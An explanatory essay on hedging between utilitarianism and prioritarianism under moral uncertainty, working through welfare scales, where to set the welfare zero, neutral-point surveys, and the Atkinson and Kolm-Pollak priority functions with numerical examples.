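# Comparing utilitarian and prioritarian value: the welfare zero, the unit and the exchange rate

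## The two theories and what hedging between them requires

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism are moral theories that rank outcomes by how well each person's life goes. Utilitarianism adds up people's well-being and ranks outcomes by the total. Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the well-being of people who are badly off, so a small benefit to one of them can count for more than a larger benefit to someone better off. Utilitarianism has influenced philosophy, economics and government for centuries, while prioritarianism is much younger. Adler and Norheim (2022) recount in *Prioritarianism in Practice* that economists have worked with the idea since the 1970s, and that philosophers began to debate it widely only after Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* in 1991.

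Someone who finds both theories plausible may want to act on a mixture of them, weighting each by how likely it is to be true. But the theories' totals are in different units, so the mixture has no meaning until someone specifies how the units relate.

### Two ways of adding up

Let w stand for a person's well-being level, a number for how well that person's whole life goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) presents the theories as two ways of scoring an outcome with n people in it:

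utilitarian score = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

prioritarian score = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The priority function g is strictly increasing, so a gain for anyone raises the score. It is also strictly concave, so each further unit of well-being adds less than the one before. The square root is a simple example. Raising g from √16 = 4 to √25 = 5 takes 9 units of well-being, and raising it again to √36 = 6 takes 11.

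Parfit's reason for bending the curve starts from a case he borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. If the family moves to the city, where the second child can get treatment, the healthy child will be at level 20 and the other at 10. In the suburb, the levels will be 25 and 9. The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30, yet Nagel held that benefiting the second child was more urgent. One explanation is that inequality between the children is bad in itself. Parfit offered another, which he named the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, the second child's own low level makes the benefit matter more, whatever the sibling's level is. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

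The two explanations have different implications when the better off lose something and nobody gains. A person who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to count that change as good in one way, while a prioritarian counts it only as a loss, because g is increasing.

The ranking in Nagel's case also depends on the choice of g. With the square root, the suburb scores 8.00 and the city 7.63, so this version of prioritarianism agrees with utilitarianism in ranking the suburb higher. The more sharply curved function −1/w gives the city −0.150 and the suburb −0.151, so it ranks the city slightly higher. Up to a constant factor, both functions belong to the Atkinson family of priority functions; the rival Kolm-Pollak family uses exponentials. Parfit gave no formula for the degree of priority and left it to judgement. Adler and Norheim accordingly treat prioritarianism as a family of rankings, with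 utilitarianism at one extreme and absolute priority for the worst off at the other.

The priority that prioritarians give to the worse off is separate from the fact that a thousand dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Utilitarians favour the poor person for that reason too, and well-being levels already include the effect. Parfit stipulated that each unit of well-being is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits a person as much as a rise from 99 to 100. Prioritarians add the moral claim that the rise from 9 to 10 matters more.

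We can state the disagreement exactly using the Pigou-Dalton condition from welfare economics. Under this condition, transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person is an improvement if one gains exactly what the other loses, the gap between them shrinks, and nobody else's level changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people at levels 10, 2, 25 and 5. Moving 3 units from the first to the second changes the levels to 7, 5, 25 and 5. The utilitarian total stays at 42, so utilitarians are indifferent. The sum of square roots rises from 11.81 to 12.12.

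The people at 25 and 5 made no difference to that comparison. Both theories satisfy Separability, the condition that unaffected people's levels of well-being never change how two outcomes rank. Both also satisfy Continuity, which rules out reversals caused by arbitrarily small changes in well-being. Among theories that rank outcomes by people's well-being alone, count every gain as good and ignore people's identities, only the prioritarian ones satisfy Pigou-Dalton, Separability and Continuity together. So someone undecided between utilitarianism and prioritarianism is in effect deciding whether to accept Pigou-Dalton.

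There are serious arguments on the utilitarian side of that question. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, starts from three premises, stated roughly here: a world that is better for every individual is better; a world with a higher total, a higher average and no more inequality is better; and "better than" is transitive. He concludes that a benefit to a worse-off person adds no more to the world's value than an equal benefit to anyone else. A prioritarian has to reject at least one premise, and all three are hard to reject. Parfit's reading of Nagel's case is also hard to reject, so a reasonable person can have some confidence in each theory.

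### Scales of measurement

What we can infer from a set of numbers depends on their type of scale. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, S. S. Stevens (1946) distinguished the scale types that researchers still use, two of which matter here.

Celsius is an interval scale. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two steps are equal on both scales, so conversion preserves comparisons of differences. It does not preserve ratios, because each scale puts its zero at a conventional point. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 is not twice 50, so it is meaningless to call a 20°C day "twice as hot" as a 10°C day.

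Length is on a ratio scale. A 20-inch rod is twice as long as a 10-inch rod, and the ratio is the same in centimetres (50.8 to 25.4). Zero metres and zero feet are the same length, as Penn State's *Interval and Ratio Levels* points out, while zero degrees Celsius and zero degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes ratio scales from interval scales by the conversions each permits. One may multiply every number on a ratio scale by a positive constant, and on an interval scale one may also add a constant.

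For a fixed group of people, utilitarianism needs only an interval scale of well-being, because adding 100 to everyone's level raises every outcome's total by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Prioritarianism that sums the square roots of people's levels needs a ratio scale, because the square root of a level depends on where the zero is, and moving the zero can reverse the ranking.

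### The running choice

Suppose someone can give either 8 units of well-being to a person at level 64 or 6 units to a person at level 16. Let g(w) = √w.

| Option | Level before | Level after | Gain in w | Gain in √w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit the person at 64 | 64 | 72 | 8 | 0.485 |
| Benefit the person at 16 | 16 | 22 | 6 | 0.690 |

Utilitarianism favours the person at 64, by 8 − 6 = 2 units. Prioritarianism favours the person at 16, by 0.690 − 0.485, or about 0.205. It would still favour the person at 16 even if their gain were reduced from 6 units to anything above 4.12, with the gain for the person at 64 kept at 8.

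The example assumes that well-being is comparable between people, so that a unit for one person is as large a benefit as a unit for the other. It also assumes that outcomes are certain unless stated otherwise, that the same people exist whichever option the agent takes, and that no rights or promises bear on the choice. Because of Separability, the calculation can leave out everyone else.

Parfit warned that figures like these suggest too much precision, and he doubted that precise differences between people's levels of well-being exist even in principle. Such imprecision would undermine a verdict that depended on the difference between −0.150 and −0.151. It matters less here, because the benefit to the person at 16 could shrink by almost a third before the prioritarian verdict changed.

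### Moral uncertainty and the hedged score

The agent in this example knows every relevant fact about the two people and still does not know what to do. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this moral uncertainty and describe an agent's confidence in a theory as a credence, a probability between 0 and 1. Here, p is the credence in utilitarianism and 1 − p is the credence in prioritarianism.

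The simplest policy is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with this policy using these two theories. In their example, Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism but unsure of the exact shape of its priority function. She has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism. All 98 versions favour one option, and utilitarianism favours the other. Under the policy, she must follow utilitarianism because it is the single theory with the highest credence.

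She could instead choose the option most likely to be right. That policy handles Tracy's case but ignores how much is at stake. In another of their examples, a doctor called Susan can give a drug to a human patient or a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks there is an even chance that the chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. If she gives all of the drug to either one, she has an even chance of doing something extremely wrong. Splitting it is slightly wrong whichever view is correct. MacAskill and colleagues think she should split it, even though splitting is certain not to be the best option. To reach that answer, she has to consider the size of each possible wrong as well as its probability.

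They propose maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by credence. This treats moral uncertainty like any other kind. We can sensibly assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, yet a person who has not worked it out can sensibly price a one-dollar bet on its being a 7 at about ten cents.

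The running choice involves no rights or promises, so an option's choiceworthiness is just the value of its outcome. Averaging then requires that each theory give meaningful differences in value and that these differences be comparable between theories.

A bare ranking of outcomes does not meet the first demand, because different scores can produce the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be produced by a quite different score, total well-being minus some measure of inequality. Rankings of risky choices narrow down the possible scores. Adler and Norheim describe a prioritarianism that ranks uncertain policies by the expected sum of g(w). Suppose g is the square root, and one person will either be at level 25 for sure or face a coin toss between 16 and 36. The sure thing scores 5 and the gamble scores (4 + 6)/2 = 5.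 This prioritarian is indifferent, so the step from 16 to 25 has the same value as the step from 25 to 36. Enough comparisons of this kind put prioritarian value on an interval scale.

They leave the unit open, though. An agent who writes g(w) = 100√w accepts the same gambles and ranks outcomes in the same way, but the prioritarian margin in the running choice becomes 20.5 instead of 0.205. That is about ten times the utilitarian margin of 2 rather than about a tenth of it, although the moral view has not changed. The two margins cannot be compared without an exchange rate between their units.

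The missing price is the exchange rate k, the number of utilitarian units of value that one prioritarian unit counts for. With it, the hedged score of an outcome is

V = p × (w₁ + … + wₙ) + (1 − p) × k × (g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ))

In the running choice, benefiting the person at 64 scores higher than benefiting the person at 16 by 2p − 0.205(1 − p)k. If the agent is evenly divided (p = 0.5) and k = 1, the difference is about 0.90, so the person at 64 gets the benefit. If k = 20 instead, the difference is about −1.05, so the person at 16 gets it. Adding the two raw scores doesn't avoid the need to choose k, because it sets k = 1 for whichever version of g the agent happened to write down. Some philosophers doubt that any value of k is correct, and those who think one is correct disagree about how to find it.

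### Four decisions, in order

The credence p comes from the agent's assessment of the arguments. The hedged score requires four further decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. The agent has to choose a measure of well-being and say which kind of life sits at zero. With the square root, calling a person's level 16 means nothing until the zero has a meaning.
2. Next comes the priority function, written out in full with its constants. √w and 100√w express the same moral view, but they need different exchange rates.
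3. The agent can then set k for that particular g. If the agent later rewrites g as 100√w, k has to fall to a hundredth of its former value.
4. If any option changes who will exist, the agent must also decide what adding a person is worth on each theory. While the population is fixed, adding a constant to g raises every outcome's score equally and has no effect on the choice. When an option creates a person, the sum gains one more term, and the constant comes with it. A utilitarian has a parallel decision to make, because the place of the welfare zero determines whether a new life raises the total or lowers it.

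## Choosing the welfare measure and its zero

Prioritarians need a measure of well-being that gives the size of a benefit before anyone decides how much the benefit matters. Some philosophers doubt that such a measure exists.

### The size of a benefit and its moral weight

Suppose we relabel every welfare level in the running example with its square root. The person at 64 is now at 8 and would rise to 8.485, while the person at 16 is now at 4 and would rise to 4.690. A utilitarian, who adds up the new numbers, favours the second person by 0.205, the same margin the prioritarian found using the old numbers. A critic can therefore say that the second person's benefit is larger, whereas the prioritarian says it is smaller but matters more.

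The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), and in *Equality versus Priority* (2015) Broome again questioned whether prioritarianism is intelligible. The objection has most force for someone who thinks that amounts of well-being get their meaning from trade-offs. We can often tell that one life is better than another, but we need more than that to say that a rise from 64 to 72 is a bigger benefit than a rise from 16 to 22. One suggestion is that the bigger benefit is the one we should choose when we can provide only one. If that is what "bigger" means, nobody can consistently say that the first benefit is bigger but the second matters more, so the function g would have no content of its own.

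In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) uses the term "content problem" for the difficulty of saying exactly what prioritarians claim. She distinguishes two answers. Primitivist prioritarians treat the quantity of a person's well-being as a basic notion that needs no definition. Technical prioritarians define that quantity through choices between gambles.

The primitivist answer is close to the way Parfit set up Nagel's case of the two children. In a shortened version of his lecture, Parfit (1997) treated the size of a benefit and how badly off its recipient is as two separate facts to be weighed against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this separation by pointing out that w and √w are rival measures. They disagree about whether the person at 64 gets the larger benefit, so at most one of them is right about these two people. We should choose between them by thinking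 about what makes lives go well, not by adjusting the measure afterwards to fit a moral ranking.

Differences in welfare seem definite in simple cases. If a doctor can spare one patient eight days of pain and another patient six days of the same pain, the first patient gets more relief, whoever has the better claim to it. It is less obvious that differences between whole lives, which combine health, work, friendship and luck, are as definite.

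Technical prioritarians can construct a welfare scale from people's preferences over lotteries, corrected for misinformation and inconsistency, as Adler and Decancq (2021) describe in *Well-Being Measurement*. If someone concerned only with their own interests is indifferent between one life for certain and a coin toss between a better life and a worse one, the certain life goes halfway between the other two on the scale. Voorhoeve, in *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, gives a similar scale from health economics, on which death at a young age scores 0 and ninety years in good health score 1. Ninety years in some poorer state of health score 0.7 if a person would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst.

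Well-being numbers derived from self-interested choices between gambles include no judgement about sharing benefits between people, so g can add one. The prioritarian in the earlier example was indifferent between leaving one person at level 25 and tossing a coin between 16 and 36, even though the gamble gives that person an average of 26 and so is better for them on this measure.

That difference can lead a prioritarian to refuse a gamble that is better for the only person it affects. In an example from Voorhoeve, that person is Arthur. One policy leaves him at 0.8 for certain, and another gives him an even chance of 1 or slightly more than 0.6. With 0.61 as the lower figure, Arthur's average under the gamble is 0.805, so the gamble is better for him. The square-root score is 0.891 for the gamble and 0.894 for the safe policy, so a prioritarian who uses that score refuses the gamble. Voorhoeve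 objects that a decision-maker who took the gamble could tell Arthur, even if it went badly, that she had chosen it for his sake.

A prioritarian can avoid this conflict by denying that average well-being across the possible outcomes determines what is good for Arthur. Perhaps a chance of losing 0.19 matters more for his own good than an equal chance of gaining 0.2. If the function that describes this prudent caution is the same as g, the conflict disappears. But the prioritarian is then adding up the numbers that describe what is good for each person under risk. Anyone who takes those numbers to be amounts of well-being will call the result utilitarianism, so Broome's objection applies again.

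Greaves argues that the intuition of priority to the worse off gives no support to the technical version of prioritarianism. The two versions can give different results. Suppose that people love risk, so that the numbers recovered from their gambles are the squares of their true well-being levels. Taking the square root of each number would apply a concave function, as the technical version requires, but it would also restore the original levels, so the "prioritarian" sum would be the plain utilitarian total. A concave function gives priority to the worse off only if the numbers it is applied to already track amounts of well-being.

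Adler and Decancq also describe a method that uses people's rankings of lives but not of gambles. The analyst then has to judge directly how large the differences between lives are. This brings back the primitivist's claim that such judgements have their own subject matter. Anyone who wants to hedge between the two theories has to accept some version of this claim, because if g had no content of its own, there would be only one theory.

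Self-reports are a more practical source of numbers. *A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, reviews the evidence on whether each one-point step on a 0–10 scale represents the same change in wellbeing, and whether the steps mean the same for different people. It concludes that any departures are probably small enough for researchers to assume both for now. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) assume the same about life satisfaction, then try to measure moral weight separately. They asked 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone by one point from different starting levels, with the importance of the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100. The median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49.

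These answers can't be treated as a direct measurement of g, because the questionnaire told people to use their own understanding of what each level represents. A respondent who answered 49 may have thought that the last step was an equal benefit for someone who needed it less, or that it was a smaller benefit. Only the first view is prioritarian, and the answers don't show which one a respondent held.

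### Why moving the zero changes one theory's verdict

An agreed measure of this kind still leaves the zero open, because numbers derived from preferences over gambles are only on an interval scale. Adler and Treich (2015) point out in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* that an interval scale is not enough for any form of prioritarianism. Changing the zero does not affect how the Kolm-Pollak function ranks outcomes, but changing the unit can. The Atkinson functions need a fixed zero.

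Lowering the zero by 40 means giving the label 0 to a life 40 units worse than the one that had it before. This raises everybody's number by 40 without changing their lives. In the running example, the two people are now at 104 and 56. The benefits are still 8 and 6, so the utilitarian still prefers the first by 2 units, but the gains measured in square roots change.

| Position of the zero | Gain in √w for the better-off person | Gain in √w for the worse-off person | Prioritarian choice |
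|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 16 | 0.555 | 2.449 | Worse-off person |
| Unchanged | 0.485 | 0.690 | Worse-off person |
| Lowered by 40 | 0.385 | 0.391 | Worse-off person, barely |
| Lowered by 50 | 0.368 | 0.361 | Better-off person |
| Lowered by 100 | 0.309 | 0.275 | Better-off person |

The prioritarian's preference switches when about 44 is added to both people's levels. The better-off person would gain 8 units and the worse-off person 6, so the prioritarian prefers the worse-off person's gain only if each unit of it counts more than 8/6, or about 1.33, times as much as a unit to the better-off person. With the square root, this relative weight depends on the ratio between the two levels. Halfway through their gains, the two people are at 68 and 19, and the weight is √(68/19), or about 1.89. Adding 44 to both levels reduces it to √(112/63), which is exactly 4/3. Adding more brings it closer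 to 1, where the prioritarian would always agree with the utilitarian.

Raising γ, the exponent that sets the degree of priority in an Atkinson function, can restore the earlier result. The square root corresponds to a γ of 0.5. With the zero lowered by 100, any Atkinson function with γ above about 0.83 favours the worse-off person again. So moving the zero need not change anyone's moral view if they also reconsider γ.

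Survey estimates of γ also depend on where the zero is set. Layard and Oparina put γ at 0.48, close to the square root, taking the bottom of the life-satisfaction scale as zero. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of their published medians gives about 0.52 with that zero and about 0.28 with the zero at 2 on the scale. An agent who takes the square root from this survey but sets the zero elsewhere is using a degree of priority that the respondents did not express.

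### Candidates for the zero

Population ethicists usually put the zero at a neutral life, one neither worth living nor worth not living. Adler does this in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). Voorhoeve describes the zero as the life at which an evaluator, thinking only of the person who would live it, is indifferent between that life and the person's never existing. This zero has a meaning independent of the mathematics, and it does not change when the options change. It is also the zero people usually have in mind when they ask whether creating someone adds value.

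Its drawback is that some lives seem worse than neutral. A life of nothing but suffering would have a negative level, and the Atkinson functions break down there, as Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, explains. They do so in different ways depending on γ:

- With γ = 1/2, the function is a multiple of the square root, and negative numbers have no real square root. One person below zero leaves the whole sum undefined.
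- With γ = 3, the function is −1/(2w²). It gives −0.5 at level −1 and −0.125 at level −2, so making a miserable person more miserable raises the score.
- With γ = 2/3, the function is three times the cube root. Two people at −8 and −1 score −9 together. If we take a unit from the one at −8 and give it to the one at −1, they score −6.24, so the function rewards taking from the worst off.

One response is to use Atkinson functions only where everyone's life is worth living. This is easy in the running example, because the two people affected are at 16 or above whatever happens and the calculation can leave out everyone else. It is much harder in public policy. Nebel argues that a decision-maker would have to be certain that nobody's welfare is, or could fall, below zero, and that no one can reasonably be certain of this about a whole society. Even a small probability of a negative level makes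 the expected score undefined or gives it one of the other two faults.

Looking for a better-behaved function on the same ratio scale does not help. Nebel proves that if levels can be both positive and negative, no prioritarian theory can meet the requirement that multiplying everyone's level by the same positive number never changes a ranking. The requirement is attractive because a ratio scale has no natural unit. The proof starts with four people at zero, (0, 0, 0, 0). By Continuity, there is some loss v such that one person's rise to 1 exactly balances another's fall to −v, which makes (1, −v, 0, 0) as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Doubling every level gives (2, −2v, 0, 0), which must also be as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Transferring 1 unit from the first person to the third, and v units from the fourth to the second, then gives (1, −v, 1, −v). Both transfers go from a better-off person to a worse-off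 one and shrink the gap between them, so by Pigou-Dalton the result is better than (2, −2v, 0, 0), and therefore better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But the last two people repeat the balanced pair, so by Separability (1, −v, 1, −v) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a contradiction.

Nebel concludes that prioritarians should give up the multiplication requirement, and with it the Atkinson family. Prioritarians who want to keep the Atkinson family need a welfare zero that nobody can fall below.

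The worst possible life, if there were one, would be such a zero by definition. Nebel doubts that there is one, because for any terrible life we can seemingly describe a much worse one with more suffering. Even if there is a worst possible life, it may be very far below the neutral life. If it is more than 44 units below, moving the zero there from the neutral life reverses the prioritarian verdict in the running choice. If it is 1,000 units below, a unit to the person at 16 counts for only about 2 per cent more than a unit to the person at 64. An agent could compensate with a very large γ, but would then be choosing γ to undo the choice of zero. This zero also has strange results when people can be added, because a life barely better than the worst possible one gets a positive level.

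Adler and Treich move the zero to a level that analysts can identify. They call the circumstances that score 0 the "zero bundle" and suggest setting its consumption at or below subsistence, the least a person can live on. Low consumption alone therefore cannot give a living person a score below zero.

Every Atkinson function causes difficulty near zero, because the marginal value of a benefit grows without limit as the recipient's level approaches zero. Adler and Treich therefore describe the zero as a point of absolute priority. Under the square root function, a benefit of fixed size to someone at zero still has a finite value, though a large one. For example, a rise from 0 to 6 counts as much as a rise from 64 to about 109.

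The weight a prioritarian gives to poorer people can depend heavily on where the zero is set. Take Adler and Treich's case, in which well-being is the logarithm of consumption, and compare a person living on $2,000 a year with one on $20,000. A utilitarian counts an extra dollar for the poorer person at 10 times an extra dollar for the richer one. A prioritarian who uses the square root and sets the zero at subsistence counts it at about 16 times if subsistence is $500, 21 times if it is $1,000 and 68 times if it is $1,900. An economist's estimate of the cost of staying alive would then determine how much priority the poorer person gets, which is a large moral question. Moreover, once the measure includes health, a person with plenty of money and constant pain may be worse off than a healthy person at subsistence, and therefore below zero.

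Adler and Treich's reason for choosing a low zero suggests a fourth candidate. They say that the zero for a given set of outcomes should be at or below the lowest level in that set. Taken literally, this lets an agent set the zero at the worst level that anyone would have under any of the options. Nobody in the calculation then has negative welfare, and the agent doesn't need a theory of neutral or worst possible lives.

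Nebel shows that if the zero is the worst level anyone could have under the available options, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives, and we can either benefit both of them by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. The zero is the level Ann stays at if we help only Bob, so the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). Their square-root scores are 2 and 1.73, so we should help both. If we add a third option, which would make each of them 100 units worse off than they are, the zero drops to that level. Helping both becomes (101, 101), with a score of 20.10, and helping only Bob becomes (100, 103), with a score of 20.15, so we should now help only Bob.

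Nobody has any reason to take the third option, which is far worse for both people than either of the others. Some philosophers accept that adding an option can change which of the others is permissible, but Nebel finds it absurd that an option like this one could. He also says that anyone able to add or remove pointless options could steer the decision.

The same weakness appears in the running choice. With only two options, the worst level is 16, and the worse-off person wins by a wide margin, as in the first row of the table. If we add an option that would leave either person at −50, the better-off person wins instead. A menu-based zero also conflicts with Separability if the "worst level" includes people whom the choice does not affect, because a miserable stranger's level can then decide which of two other people gets help. Parfit objected to a different theory on the ground that research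 into the lives of ancient Egyptians cannot be relevant to whether to have children today. A similar objection applies here, because a menu-based zero can make such research relevant to whom to help.

Adler has not settled on one answer. He used the neutral life in his 2012 book. In their 2015 article, he and Treich preferred the lowest level, though they admitted that this might give odd ratios between other lives. According to Nebel, Adler takes no particular view in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). For the choice in the running example, the neutral life is the best of the four. Its meaning does not depend on the set of options or the price of food, and both people are far enough above it for the square root to work. An agent who keeps this zero will need a different function for decisions that might involve lives worse than neutral.

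### Asking people where a life becomes neutral

The agent still has to find the neutral life on whatever scale the data use, which researchers have tried to do by asking people. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to compare charities by their effects on well-being, defines the neutral point as the place on a well-being scale that is equivalent to non-existence. Dupret and Plant (2026) collect eight results for the institute in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*. Two each come from Samuelsson and colleagues, Moss at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and Jamison and colleagues, and one each from Peasgood and colleagues and the research firm IDinsight. All eight are on a 0–10 scale, some after conversion from 0–100.

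| Survey | What people had to judge | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDinsight | Where on the ladder life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
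| Moss | The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Moss | The minimally acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average is 2.82, or 2.58 when Dupret and Plant weight it by sample size, but it combines answers to different questions. Answers to most of the questions about death, non-existence or a life worth living fell between 0.5 and 2.6. The answer to the question about the balance of satisfaction was just above the middle of the scale, and the answer to the one about a minimally acceptable year was higher still. A person could answer each question differently without contradicting themselves, since someone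 who is more dissatisfied than satisfied may still be glad to be alive. Several samples are also very small, and Moss's and Jamison's scales mix different kinds of well-being.

Dupret and Plant explain why reasoning alone does not settle the matter either. A neutral point of 5 has a rationale, because someone neither satisfied nor dissatisfied might seem to have zero well-being. But many people report less than 5, and this neutral point would imply that extending their lives is bad for them. A neutral point of 0 avoids that result but implies that no life on the scale can be bad, even one of constant agony. Anything in between avoids both results but looks arbitrary.

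The right question depends on what well-being is. If it consists of happiness, a life is neutral when its good and bad feelings balance, which may well be at 5 on a happiness scale, whatever the public thinks. If it consists of people's own judgements of their lives, the case for letting them say where their lives stop being worth continuing is stronger. Dupret and Plant suggest that the two views may fit together, since people might expect a life at 2 out of 10 for satisfaction to be about neutral for happiness. A survey that measured both in the same people could test this guess.

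Averaging is also a problem when people use the response scale differently or disagree about ethics. Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues observe that most research on self-reported well-being assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. If they don't, two people who both answer 2 may have different levels of well-being. A contributor to the discussion of *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, the institute's pilot study, notes that some people think existence is always better than non-existence, while others think a life of unrelenting suffering could be worse than death. An average of their answers would represent neither view.

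The surveys show how people answer a particular question and how much their answers change when the question changes, but an agent can't use them to determine which question defines zero. Dupret and Plant recommend that analysts try several neutral points and report how much their results change.

The square root is undefined for negative numbers, so a prioritarian who uses it cannot value a life below the neutral point. The choice of neutral point within this range can therefore determine whether the theory gives any answer. In Layard and Oparina's UK sample, 3 per cent of people rated their life satisfaction at 0, 8 per cent at 2 or lower and 32 per cent at 5 or lower. If those ratings stood for whole lives, these groups would have welfare below zero at neutral points of 0.56, 2.82 and 5.30 respectively.

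The surveys ask about a point in time or a year, however, rather than a whole life, and this matters to utilitarians too. One way to calculate lifetime welfare is to subtract the neutral point from each year's score and add up the results. Raising the neutral point by 1 then lowers lifetime welfare by 80 units for someone who lives 80 years and by 30 for someone who lives 30. Because the shift is no longer the same for everyone, the utilitarian ranking can change even when the population is fixed.

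Dupret and Plant give the example of saving someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. With a neutral point of 5, the extra years are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units, and with a neutral point of 2 they are worth 150. Suppose the alternative is to raise 100 other people by one point for a year, which is worth 100 units wherever the neutral point is. A utilitarian should help the 100 people if the neutral point is 5, and save the life if it is 2.

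## Choosing the priority function and stating its units

Once an agent has a welfare measure and a zero, it next decides how quickly benefits lose moral value as their recipients become better off. Prioritarians usually take the priority function g from one of two families, each with one adjustable parameter.

Atkinson: g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log w when γ = 1

Kolm-Pollak: g(w) = −e^(−λw)

γ and λ are positive, and raising either gives more priority to the worse off. When γ is above 1, w^(1−γ) falls as w rises, so dividing by 1 − γ, which is negative, keeps the Atkinson function increasing. Kolm-Pollak values are all negative and rise towards zero as people become better off.

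The slope of g at a given level shows how much a small benefit counts there. The Atkinson slope is w^(−γ), so a small benefit to someone at level a counts (b/a)^γ times as much as the same benefit to someone at level b. This relative weight depends on the ratio of the two levels. The Kolm-Pollak slope is λe^(−λw), which gives a relative weight of e^(λ(b−a)) that depends on the difference between the levels instead.

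In the running choice, the two people are at 16 and 64, so the ratio between them is 4 and the gap is 48. With γ = 0.5, a small benefit to the person at 16 counts twice as much as the same benefit to the person at 64. Setting λ to 0.0144 also gives a factor of two for this pair, but the two functions give different relative weights for other pairs.

| Levels compared | Extra weight for the worse-off person, Atkinson (γ = 0.5) | Extra weight, Kolm-Pollak (λ = 0.0144) |
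|---|---|---|
| 16 and 64 | 2.00 times | 2.00 times |
| 32 and 80 (both 16 higher) | 1.58 times | 2.00 times |
| 32 and 128 (both doubled) | 2.00 times | 4.00 times |
| 1 and 4 | 2.00 times | 1.04 times |

Nebel recounts an example from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that illustrates the difference. The French strikes of May 1968 ended with an agreement to raise everyone's pay by the same percentage. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 pounds more, and executives on 800 got 100 more. The radicals felt cheated, because the gap had grown even though the ratio was the same. Someone who feels the same way about well-being as well as pay has a reason to prefer the Kolm-Pollak family.

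### Finding γ and λ from a leaky transfer

Few people have direct intuitions about γ or λ, but many have views about transfers. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, calls a transfer non-leaky if the recipient gains exactly as much as the other person loses. The Pigou-Dalton principle concerns non-leaky transfers. We can measure how strongly someone prioritizes the worse off by asking how much leakage they would accept in a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one.

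Suppose we take a small amount of well-being from the person at 64, and a share L of it disappears before the rest reaches the person at 16. The transfer breaks even if each unit that arrives counts 1/(1 − L) times as much as each unit taken. Setting this equal to the weights above gives

γ = log(1/(1 − L)) / log(64/16)

λ = log(1/(1 − L)) / (64 − 16)

| Largest acceptable loss | Weight on the person at 16 | γ | λ |
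|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.16 | 0.0046 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.0144 |
| 75% | 4 | 1.00 | 0.0289 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.66 | 0.0480 |

The question used to set γ has to be about well-being, not dollars. A dollar does more good for a poorer person, so a γ based on dollars would reflect that difference as well as priority to the worse off.

For an agent who would accept losing half, the priority function is the square root or its Kolm-Pollak counterpart. A weaker priority is enough to favour the person at 16 in the running choice. Atkinson functions favour that person if γ is above about 0.23, and Kolm-Pollak functions do so if λ is above about 0.006. Anyone who would accept a loss of 27 per cent or more therefore favours the person at 16 with either family.

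To help choose between the families, the agent can also ask what loss would be acceptable in a transfer from someone at 200 to someone at 100. The square root implies a loss of up to 29 per cent, and the Kolm-Pollak function with λ = 0.0144 implies up to 76 per cent. If the agent's own answer is close to one of these figures, that supports the corresponding family. An answer of 5 per cent would fit neither, and the agent would have to reconsider one of the two answers or look for a different function.

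Modest answers about small transfers can also have extreme implications. *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution* (Nebel and Stefánsson 2021) shows that, for a family of broadly prioritarian theories, reasonable aversion to small inequalities implies unreasonable aversion to large ones, including some in which half the population would gain an arbitrarily large amount.

The Kolm-Pollak function with λ = 0.0144 has an implication of this kind. Two people at level 0 each have a Kolm-Pollak value of −1. If one of them loses 48 units, that person's value falls to −2. The other person's value can rise towards 0 but never reach it, so even a gain of a million units would not make up for the loss. The same holds for any two people who start at the same level.

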